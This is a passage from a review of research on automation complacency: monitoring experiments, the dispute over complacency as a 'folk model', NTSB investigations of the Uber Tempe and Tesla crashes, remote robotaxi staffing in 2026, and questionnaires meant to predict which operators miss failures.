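Bagheri and Jamieson ended that paper by calling for a comparison with an optimal rate of looking, and they supplied one a few months later in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the three tasks in the flight simulation. By their calculation, the best division was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. People whose automation stayed highly reliable incurred higher penalties than the others but became more efficient over time, which the researchers again considered inconsistent with complacency.

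By contrast, the square-root formula supports longer gaps between checks when automation is good. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which good automation missed two and poor automation missed seven. If the harm from a failure grows steadily until someone notices it, people with good automation should leave gaps about 1.9 times as long as people with poor automation. Some of their longer gaps would then be sensible.

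The deadline formula comes closer to Bagheri and Jamieson's result. Participants had ten seconds to catch a failure, so the best interval between looks is ten seconds at either level of reliability, provided that catching failures is worth the effort. The same interval can therefore be reasonable under one description of the losses and neglectful under another. A company would have to decide which description fits each kind of robot failure before its eye-tracking data could show complacency.

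### Looking without noticing

Duley and colleagues (1997) tested whether people miss failures only because they are looking elsewhere. They superimposed the automated task's display on the tracking display, so anyone looking at the tracking task was also looking at the gauges. Participants still missed failures, even though they were looking in the right place.

Duley and colleagues' result is a problem for anyone who treats gaze as a record of attention. It is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the "eye-mind hypothesis", which, according to *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects*, holds that people are mentally processing whatever they are looking at.

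Researchers can also be wrong about where operators need to look. In a study by Hunter and Parush, university students watching two aircraft on converging paths tended to look back and forth between the aircraft instead of at the point where they would collide. An analyst who had defined a check as a look at the collision point would have wrongly concluded that the students were neglecting the task. The study used only one scenario and a fairly inaccurate eye tracker, so it supports caution in defining a check more than it supports a general rule about how people scan.

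People do not necessarily notice more when they look more, either. *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* describes an experiment by Landry, Sheridan and Yufik in which 14 people with no experience of air traffic control looked for conflicts among 14 moving targets. They caught few of the conflicts, and they did not look significantly more often at the targets they identified as being in conflict than at the others. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but it would have been hard to tell from the gaze data alone which conflicts a participant had noticed.

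For a robot operator, then, a long period without a look at a camera feed is better evidence than a look. An operator who never opened the feed could not have seen the robot stopped in the road unless another display showed it, but one who opened the feed may still have missed it. Live gaze tracking at work also can't show whether operators noticed what they looked at.

Duley and colleagues' result also complicates the definition of complacency. If complacency means looking too rarely, their participants' misses weren't due to complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains complacency mainly in terms of attention, which can include such misses because attention can wander while the eyes stay still. But if researchers attribute misses to complacency whether or not people looked, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

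### The "folk model" dispute

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made that criticism of the whole concept in 2002, as did Dekker and Erik Hollnagel in 2004. They called complacency a "folk model", meaning an everyday explanation that sounds scientific without explaining anything. They objected that people who use the term replace one label with another. These people say an operator missed a failure because of complacency, then explain complacency as overconfidence, but neither label describes a process that anyone could observe. Such explanations are also hard to disprove and easy to stretch to new situations, because almost any missed signal will fit them.

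The range of definitions in use supports this complaint. A 2012 conference paper by the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, as summarised by Aerossurance, listed definitions of complacency based on boredom, contentment, overconfidence and a low index of suspicion, among others. Operators who are bored may need quite different help from those who are contented.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending the related concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support these concepts and that researchers can measure them separately from task performance, through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires. They also rejected the charge that the concepts are unfalsifiable.

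Computational models can help here too because, unlike folk models, they make predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000) describes a computer simulation that uses simple learning networks. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effects of variable reliability and more complex tasks, and the effect of occasionally returning control to the operator. Reproducing known results is an easier test than predicting new ones, though, and the simulation describes what people do, not how often they should check.

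The reply succeeds as a defence of measurement, because the claim that operators look at a display less when its automation is reliable can be tested and proved wrong. Bagheri and Jamieson's data partly contradicted one such claim, that the neglect grows with exposure. But showing that researchers can measure trust doesn't show that they have measured complacency. That also requires comparing an operator's monitoring with a standard for how much is enough, which few experiments have done. Parasuraman and Manzey offered their later model, in which personal, situational and automation-related factors interact, as a framework to guide research, and it is so broad that it could fit most results.

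Dekker and his colleagues are more convincing about the word "complacency" than about the behaviour it describes. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less. But attributing a failure to complacency explains nothing when the failure is the only evidence of complacency. Innes-Jones proposed asking instead whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. This distinction is more useful because an operator who didn't know that a robot could stop without raising an alert needs information, while one who knew and judged the risk acceptable may be responding to the company's incentives.

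## Accident investigations and studies of systems in use

Accident investigators study people doing real work with real consequences, which few laboratory researchers can do. But they start from a bad outcome, so they learn a lot about one operator's lapse and little about how often other operators lapse without harm. The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which a self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian while a camera recorded the person supervising the car. The details below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

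### The Tempe crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo with its own driving software. The operator sat in the driver's seat and had to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also marked unusual events on a tablet. At 9:58 p.m., on the second lap of a route she knew well, the car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

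The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing outside crosswalks. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed its response for a second, as designed, and did not brake hard even after that, because Uber relied on the operator to act. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so the operator was the only protection left when that software failed. In a simulation by Volvo, its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements.

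The inward-facing camera recorded which way the operator was looking. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down at the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. The last one began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

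The investigators also worked out what an attentive driver could have done. The car was leaving a curve when its sensors first detected the woman, and drivers in a curve don't usually scan beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time, but the operator was looking down throughout those 1.9 seconds.

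An operator who looked down for two seconds at the wrong moment could have missed the chance to stop in time, and this operator often looked down for longer. Few people could keep checking that often for a whole shift with nothing to do but watch, which is a reason not to make a person the only safeguard.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That is plausible, but the visibility test was easier than the operator's task. A police officer who knew there was a pedestrian to look for drove the car towards the site at 5 miles per hour and reported seeing a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. An operator at 45 miles per hour who had watched an empty road for 19 minutes might have been slower to notice a pedestrian, even without a phone.

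### Recordings that nobody checked in time

Uber had two records of the operator's behaviour before the crash, the tablet's log and the camera's video. The log alone would have given little cause for concern. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was about to disengage. She took manual control three seconds later, marked the event on the tablet and switched the automation back on. About four minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A quick reaction to an alert is therefore weak evidence of how well someone watches when there is no alert.

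The log then stayed empty until the crash. A careful operator with nothing to mark would have left the same empty log, so it became useful only when the investigators combined it with other evidence. The operator told them that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the log showed that she hadn't. The video alone could not have settled this, because her phone was outside the camera's view. Together, the log and the video showed that she was looking down for some reason other than using the tablet.

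Uber's managers could have watched the video at any time. The company said managers made random spot checks, but it could not document how often because it recorded only the checks that found a violation. It also said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

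The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her video before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had never been disciplined. In late 2017 she received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A manager who relied on her personnel record would have had no reason to choose her video for review.

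The 18 violations are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many checks managers made. If they had checked 20 operators, phone use would have been nearly universal in that group, but if they had checked 2,000 shifts, it would have been rare. Because the checks usually followed a report, even a complete count would have overstated how common phone use was among all operators. Uber had evidence that some operators neglected the road, but could not use it to work out how common this was.

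More systematic checking would have been feasible. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. If all the operators worked on the same day and a supervisor watched three minutes of video from each, this would take less than 13 hours, or about 48 minutes per supervisor. An operator who looked down as often as this one did would be looking down for about a minute of the average clip. Such a check would have been less useful for catching brief or occasional lapses, but this operator's lapses were long and frequent.

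Uber had also removed a less formal check. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB noted that a second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver of her duties. That person would presumably also have noticed that a television show was playing.

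After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

### What the NTSB meant by complacency

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed, all as a result of an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing and weak state oversight as contributing factors.

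In its findings, the NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The evidence that she was distracted is very strong, but the evidence that complacency caused it is indirect. The investigators did not compare her behaviour with her manual driving on the same road or with her first trips using the automation. Complacency would be a good explanation if she had watched the road closely at first and looked down more as uneventful trips accumulated. If she had been watching videos from the start, a habit of using her phone at work would explain the behaviour just as well.

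The distinction matters more for prevention than for blame. An employer can deal with a phone habit by keeping phones out of the car. But if an operator's attention wanders because of long experience with reliable automation, an operator without a phone may look at something else instead.

The NTSB also wrote that research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. That is too strong, because people in the flight and radar experiments monitored well when monitoring was their only task. This was not true of the Tempe operator, who had brought something else to watch.

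### Steering force as a sign of attention

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X steered out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's system for partly automated driving. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's failure to respond, because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the system. It added that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness".

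The car used torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, to estimate attention, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Torque is easy to record, but it is a poor sign of attention because it depends on the hands and not the eyes. A driver can rest one hand on the wheel while playing a game with the other, and a driver who is watching the road may hold the wheel too lightly to register.

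Later data show that the second error is common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. The driver had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of those warnings, so torque was an unreliable measure even of whether the driver was holding the wheel. The trial also examined how drivers adapted to the warnings.

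In the Mountain View crash, the sensor detected no hands on the wheel during the last six seconds, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). That fits the NTSB's explanation, but it is a weak warning sign if the sensor often detects no hands for that long when drivers are attentive. The driver may also have been looking away well before those six seconds.

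The same article reports that the driver had said Autopilot steered towards this spot on earlier trips, and that data from the car showed he had corrected it. This complicates the usual account of complacency, because he had seen the automation fail there and so was not simply assuming that it never would. His earlier corrections may have taught him that he could always catch the error, or he may have been too absorbed to notice where he was, but in either case knowing about the failure did not ensure that he was watching for it.

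The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket in 1995 shows a different weakness in records of checking, since operators can check a system regularly and still miss its errors. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, a cable came loose from its satellite navigation antenna, and the equipment switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The ship sailed on for about 34 hours and ended up some 17 miles off course. The crew regularly plotted the estimated positions but did not properly compare them with those from an independent radio navigation receiver on board. The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automated bridge as well as poor training and design.

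A log of how often the officers checked the ship's position would have made them look diligent unless it also recorded whether each check used an independent source. Similarly, a robot operator might repeatedly confirm a green status tile without opening a camera. The operator would make a normal number of checks, but every check would miss the same fault.

### Inattention that ends without a crash

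Investigators see almost none of the inattention that ends without harm. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked away for 26.5 seconds. This was far more dangerous than an ordinary glance away, but it had no consequences because nobody was crossing. If the woman had crossed on another night, nobody would have analysed that look or the 23 looks that preceded the crash.

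It is hard to judge from accidents how much inattention matters. The operator looked down for about a third of the time, so there was about a one-in-three chance of finding her looking down at any random moment. That she was looking down before the crash is therefore weak evidence by itself that her inattention caused it. The case is convincing because investigators reconstructed when the operator could have seen the woman and how quickly the car could stop.

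Knowing the outcome can also make an earlier decision look worse than it did at the time. Keeping only one operator in each car now looks reckless, but by the time of the crash Uber's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The company's records since September 2016 listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the test car. Managers could have mistaken that history for proof that one operator was enough, when it mostly showed that situations where an inattentive operator would cause a death were rare.

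The NTSB has also identified overreliance on automation as part of the cause of Tesla crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. These investigations help explain how such failures happen. They cannot be used to estimate how many Autopilot drivers are inattentive, because the NTSB selects which crashes to investigate and nobody investigates ordinary commutes in the same detail.

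Field studies of drivers fill part of this gap by recording ordinary trips. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh, Cicchino and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month. Ten drove a Volvo that could control its speed and keep itself in the centre of the lane, and ten drove a Range Rover that controlled only its speed. The researchers checked video for signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

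Drivers who used the Volvo's lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show such signs at the end of the month as at the beginning. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove without the system. The drivers seem to have become less attentive over several weeks, whereas people with reliable automation in the eye-tracking flight experiment began to check more often again after half an hour.

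Ten drivers are too few to estimate the size of the effect in general, and a driver can take both hands off the wheel and still watch the road. Drivers also choose when to switch automation on, so if they use it mainly on quiet roads, some of the difference from manual driving reflects easier conditions. This affects the comparison between the beginning and end of the month less, unless drivers changed where they used the system.

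In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), the MIT researchers Morando, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer analysed 290 occasions when drivers on motorways switched Autopilot off themselves without any emergency. Drivers spent less time looking at the road and more time looking at things unrelated to driving before they switched it off than afterwards. With Autopilot on, 22 percent of looks down or towards the centre of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds, and drivers did not make up for this with longer looks at the road.

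The study compares each driver with themselves a short time later, so differences between careful and careless people cannot explain the result. But a driver about to take over may already be paying more attention than usual. Attention might be worse during the long stretches when the driver doesn't intend to do anything, which are the periods that matter most for complacency.

An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019), reached a more favourable conclusion. It covered more than 112,000 miles driven with Autopilot on and examined thousands of moments when drivers switched it off, including many in difficult situations. The study concluded that the drivers stayed fairly ready to act. However, drivers who switch Autopilot off because of a problem have usually noticed the problem, so a sample of these moments will include few problems that drivers missed. It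 can show that drivers often catch problems, but not what share they catch.

These findings may be compatible, since drivers could look away more with automation on and still look back at the road in time for most difficulties. Some of the better performers in the four-hour experiment with unmanned vehicles showed a similar pattern. None of these field studies measured a detection rate, because none had an independent list of the automation failures that drivers should have noticed.

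### Remote robotaxi staff in 2026

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven US companies with self-driving vehicles how their remote staff work. Replies came from Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. They cover robotaxis, shuttles and trucks. Markey did not write to companies that run robots on pavements, so the letters contain no comparable figures for delivery-robot operators like those described earlier.

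| Company | What remote staff may do | What the company records or reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck asks | Every session, linked to the person's user account |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Every proposal, plus screen recordings of shifts |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Interactions, including whether and how fast staff resolved them |
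| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | Detailed logs of remote interactions |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it slowly | All remote actions, with weekly audits of selected sessions |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Every interaction, with scores for correctness and handling time |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | All inputs, with supervisors watching performance live |

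Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. The company said that nobody had used it outside training.

Waymo was the only company to give staff numbers. It has roughly 70 agents on duty at any time, about half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. All the staff who deal with collisions are in the US. With some 3,000 vehicles, Waymo has about 43 per agent on duty, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. In its letter, Waymo also mentions 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 for each hour an agent is on duty.

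That still doesn't show how busy the agents are. If half of the trips led to one request, an agent would get a request every three and a half minutes on average. If one trip in 50 did, the average gap would be about an hour and a half. An agent with frequent requests might become careless through repetition, while one with few might get bored and be slow to understand the scene when a request came. A company would have to look for different signs of trouble in each case.

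Markey's office reported that all seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility said the figures were confidential business information. May Mobility also argued that companies count these sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Even within Waymo, one request may concern a path around an obstacle and another whether the car is clean. This is a good reason not to rank companies by a single number, but a
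 weak reason not to publish the numbers with definitions of what they count.

Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. Motional gave no totals, so the drop doesn't show that staff intervene less often. The share could have fallen because other kinds of request increased. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

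If so, most of a Waymo agent's answers arrive too late to matter, and the car can reject the rest. These are sensible protections against careless answers, but an agent who has learned that the car usually resolves the situation by itself might put less effort into examining the scene. Measuring handling time could add to the pressure to answer quickly, although Waymo also scores correctness and, after a mistake, immediately withdraws the agent's certification until they complete further training.

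The letters describe many ways to prevent inattention but give no data on how attentive the staff are. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks web browsing and video on work computers. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, and Aurora restricts them. These rules address the kind of distraction involved in Tempe, but they would be hard to enforce for operators who work from home. Tesla wrote that its software has "fail-safes to detect and address inattentiveness or distraction", but did not explain what they measure or how often they are right.

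Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, while May Mobility's staff work under eight hours and get ten minutes' rest after every 75 minutes of work. The longest laboratory experiment described earlier lasted four hours, so it provides little evidence about the last third of an Aurora shift.

Most of the records begin when a session begins, so they can show how an agent handled a request but not what the agent was doing while waiting. This is reasonable for staff who have no duty to watch vehicles between requests. May Mobility's screen recordings could also show, for instance, whether someone opened the side cameras before approving a manoeuvre, but not whether the person looked at the picture. Waymo had an outside organisation, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance in 2025. The audit examined training, procedures and the limits of the agents' role,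 and Waymo did not report any measure of attention from it.

On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the companies' remote operations. A standard record of requests, wrong answers and response times would show how often remote staff make mistakes, though not why they make them.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives more detail on the Waymo car that passed a school bus after a remote worker's mistake. The bus had stopped in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past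 the bus. Nobody was hurt.

The automation had stopped correctly, and the human agent's answer led it to do the wrong thing. This was an error of commission, unlike the failure to notice the woman in Tempe. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so an overseas connection was not the cause. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which is far too short to hide a stop arm that stayed out throughout the exchange, though a single bad connection could have been much slower. The agent may also have been misled by the four other cars that passed the bus before the reply.

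Waymo says it logs every interaction, so it should know how long the agent took to reply. A reply within a second would suggest the agent had hardly looked, while a slow one would make it more likely that the agent misread the scene or had an unclear picture. The NTSB has not published that figure or determined a cause. Austin's school district had also reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin incident is therefore part of a wider problem, in which the remote agent may have played only a small role.

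Even a complete log of this one exchange would not show how attentive the agent generally is. An agent who answered 200 questions a shift and got 99.9 percent of them right would still make a mistake every five shifts on average. Waymo would need to compare the agent's error rate on similar questions with that of colleagues to tell whether the agent was careless or a careful agent who made one error, and it has published neither rate.

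Results from drivers also apply only partly to agents like this one. A driver must notice trouble unprompted and may have two seconds to act, whereas a Waymo agent gets a specific question while the car stays in control. Another Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent could not have prevented the collision by paying more attention between calls.

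A remote operator also faces no physical danger and cannot feel the car brake or swerve, which might make it easier to stop paying attention, although the driver in Mountain View didn't respond even with his own life at stake. The Tempe evidence is most relevant to remote operators who must watch robots continuously and notice trouble unprompted, especially when they work alone and nobody reviews how they watch.

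## Questionnaires and differences between operators

People who had the same kind of automation in the 1993 flight experiment differed a good deal from one another. Parasuraman and colleagues found that those with constant automation detected 33 percent of its failures on average, but that in one ten-minute block as many as half of them detected none.

Chance could have produced many of those zeros, so they don't show that half of the group were complacent people. If good automation missed two malfunctions per block, as in the later replication, someone with a one-in-three chance of catching each failure would miss both in 44 percent of blocks. With poor automation, which missed seven, the same person would miss them all in 6 percent of blocks. A score of zero with good automation is therefore weak evidence about any one person.

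To show that some people are reliably worse at monitoring, researchers have to follow them over many blocks or predict in advance who will do badly. They use questionnaires to try to predict this.

### Disposition and behaviour

In *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) distinguished complacent behaviour from complacency potential, a person's disposition to become complacent. This disposition consists of attitudes that a person brings to the job, such as overconfidence in machines.

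In their account, these attitudes may lead to complacent behaviour only when combined with other conditions, such as heavy workload, fatigue or inexperience with the equipment. They give the example of a pilot who skips some items on a takeoff checklist for years without trouble. The habit affects safety only when one of the skipped items has failed and another condition is present, such as a busy crew.

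This distinction is sensible, but it makes the claim that the questionnaire measures a disposition hard to disprove. If someone with a high score monitors well, a defender of the questionnaire can always reply that the conditions weren't right. For a fair test, researchers have to state in advance which conditions should bring the disposition out.

### What the questionnaires ask

To measure the disposition, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 statements about automation, and four readers familiar with aviation incident reports chose 20 of them. Sixteen count towards the score and four are fillers. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so scores can run from 16 to 80. One statement is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Others concern medical scanners, automatic landing systems, library card catalogues and video recorders. None of the published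 statements is about how often the person checks a machine.

The researchers gave this Complacency-Potential Rating Scale to 139 undergraduates, who scored 58 on average with a standard deviation of 6. Three months later, 44 of them filled it in again. Their two scores correlated at 0.87, so the scale seems to measure something fairly stable.

Singh and colleagues also reported an internal consistency of 0.90. This figure, Cronbach's alpha, is close to 1 when people answer all the items in a consistent way. But it doesn't fit their other results. The largest factor (the strongest common pattern in the answers) accounted for only 19 percent of the variation, and its eigenvalue, a measure of its size, was 3.05. With 16 items, alpha can then be no higher than

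(16/15) × (1 − 1/3.05) ≈ 0.72.

A later sample of 475 people gave 0.74 for the 12 items that the original article lists by factor, which suggests that the lower figure is more accurate. At that level, one person's score is uncertain by about 6 points either way, or about one standard deviation. The scale can therefore compare groups, but it can't reliably rank two people whose scores are close.

The later sample came from work to develop a revised scale, published in 2019. The scale has ten items, none of which mentions a particular device. Five concern handing work to machines, for example "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." The other five concern monitoring, for example "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." Internal consistency was 0.84 for the workload items and 0.77 for the monitoring items.

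Answers to the two sets of items correlated at only 0.14. Someone who is glad to give work to a machine may still intend to watch it closely, so a company using the revised scale to assess robot operators would mainly want the monitoring items. Scores on the original scale had almost no correlation with answers to those items (0.05), which is a serious problem for a scale meant to measure complacency potential.

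### How well the scores predict missed failures

The main evidence for the original scale comes from *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh et al., 1993). Twenty-four non-pilots took part in a version of the flight simulation. Among those with high scores for complacency potential, higher scores went with lower detection rates, a correlation of −0.42 that the researchers called modest.

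The relationship may be weaker than "modest". The correlation of −0.42 accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in detection, and only among the high scorers. If they were half of the participants, the result rests on 12 people, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.80 and +0.20. Looking for a relationship in several subgroups also makes a chance finding more likely.

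In 2001, Prinzel, DeVries, Freeman and Mikulka tested 40 students on the same kind of task. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that high scorers with constant automation were significantly worse at detecting failures than the other three groups. Those groups, including high scorers with variable automation, did about equally well. This result is better evidence than the correlation because, in theory, a complacent disposition should matter most when automation behaves steadily.

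However, the high scorers were also worse at the manual tracking task, with an average error of 30 compared with 16 for low scorers, and they rated their workload as higher. If they had neglected the automated task to concentrate on the manual ones, their tracking should have been at least as good as anyone's. Their poor results on both tasks suggest that they found the whole session harder. The scale may have identified people who struggle with several tasks at once, which an employer could test more directly by giving applicants a set of tasks to do together.

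The revised scale has a different weakness, which is that its developers tested it against what people said they would do. They asked the 475 respondents, recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would check various automated systems, such as a self-driving car they were riding in. The more respondents regarded monitoring as a waste of time, the less often they said they would check (a correlation of −0.38). The original scale did not significantly predict these answers.

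That result shows only that people's answers to two similar sets of questions agree, not that the scale predicts what they do. Respondents risked nothing by claiming that they would watch constantly, and few had any experience of supervising dangerous machines. The developers recommended testing the scale with eye tracking or with the time people take to notice failures. Published tests of that kind are hard to find, and neither scale has been shown to predict which robot operators will miss failures.

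Asking people how much they trust machines does not solve the problem either. In the same sample, people who generally tend to trust machines said they would check only slightly less often than others (−0.15). Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-tracking data showed a link in the same direction.

### Whether boredom matters

Researchers disagree about whether people who are easily bored are more likely to become complacent. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that boredom and complacency are distinct, because their participants monitored well when monitoring was their only task, which was presumably dull. Prinzel objects that they never measured boredom, and that monitoring can be demanding as well as boring.

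The 2001 replication included a 28-item questionnaire on boredom proneness. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of complacency research (Gawron, 2019), reports a correlation of 0.60 between its scores and complacency potential. Prinzel reports average boredom scores of 25.9 for people with high complacency potential and 14.9 for those with low potential. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a difference as statistically strong as the one he reports would normally imply a correlation of 0.8 or more. But both indicate that people who are more prone to boredom tend to score higher on the complacency scale.

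It is much less certain whether boredom proneness is related to missed failures. Prinzel reports a significant correlation between boredom proneness and task performance but gives no figure for it. DeVries (2001), in *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent, but that thesis used the same three questionnaires and shares an author with the replication, so it may not be independent confirmation. Overall, the evidence suggests that easily bored people tend to score high on the complacency scale. A link with their actual monitoring is plausible but poorly documented.

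The third questionnaire measured everyday absent-mindedness, with questions such as whether the person fails to notice signposts. Its correlation with complacency potential was 0.71, which is surprisingly high because most items on the complacency scale are about the merits of cash machines and similar devices. If the figure is right, the complacency scale may measure general carelessness as much as an attitude to automation.

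### Why a group result does not describe one operator

These studies compare people with one another, but a company that wants a warning during a shift needs to know how one person changes over time. The pattern within one person can differ from the pattern across people, and can even be the reverse. In this invented example, three operators rate their trust in the robots from 1 to 10 on two shifts, and the company counts how often they check the cameras.

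| Operator | Trust, first shift | Checks per hour, first shift | Trust, second shift | Checks per hour, second shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 18 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Across the operators' averages, each extra point of trust goes with three fewer checks per hour, but when any one operator's trust rises by a point, that operator makes two more. Both patterns could easily occur together, because people who trust robots may check less in general, while anyone who checks carefully for a whole shift and finds nothing wrong may trust the robots a little more by the end. A supervisor who knew only the group result and treated rising trust as a warning would be wrong about all three operators.

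In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) used six datasets with many measurements of each person to compare variation between people with variation within each person. The averages agreed fairly well, but the variance was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. They warned that researchers who rely on group data may overestimate how accurately their results describe individuals.

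Group results can safely be applied to individuals when a process is ergodic, which roughly means that it works the same way in everyone and doesn't change over time. Monitoring probably isn't ergodic, since some of Bagheri and Jamieson's participants changed how often they looked within one experiment. However, the six data sets did not concern people supervising machines, and a group result may still hold for a particular operator, which can only be established by measuring that operator repeatedly.

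Psychologists call a stable difference between people a "trait" and a temporary condition a "state". An operator whose traits suit the work can still perform it in a poor state, for example when tired. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, examined both traits and states in a simulation in which people operated several drones with automated support.

### Selection, training and the shift itself

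A company could use a questionnaire to choose operators, but the benefit would be small. Suppose that the correlation of −0.42 held for all applicants and that both scores and detection rates followed a bell curve. Of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher complacency score would be the worse monitor about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If the company rejected the highest-scoring fifth, about a quarter of those rejected would have been better monitors than the average applicant. If detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this policy would raise the average rate by about 3 points.

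Real applicants would also know what answer the company wanted when asked, for example, whether monitoring is a waste of time.

Selecting operators for an apparently good trait can also backfire. Prinzel describes an experiment on self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to do a task. Participants with high self-efficacy performed better overall and had lower complacency scores. But when the workload was high, they kept doing the tracking task by hand, although they could have passed it to the automation, and they performed worse than less confident participants. A company that hired the most confident applicants might therefore get operators who do well on quiet shifts but poorly on busy ones.

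Training is a more promising use for questionnaires, because a wrong score does less harm there. If an operator answers that robots rarely need watching, an instructor can ask why, and may discover that the operator doesn't know about a fault that raises no alert. The company wouldn't need to treat the total score as a measurement of the person.

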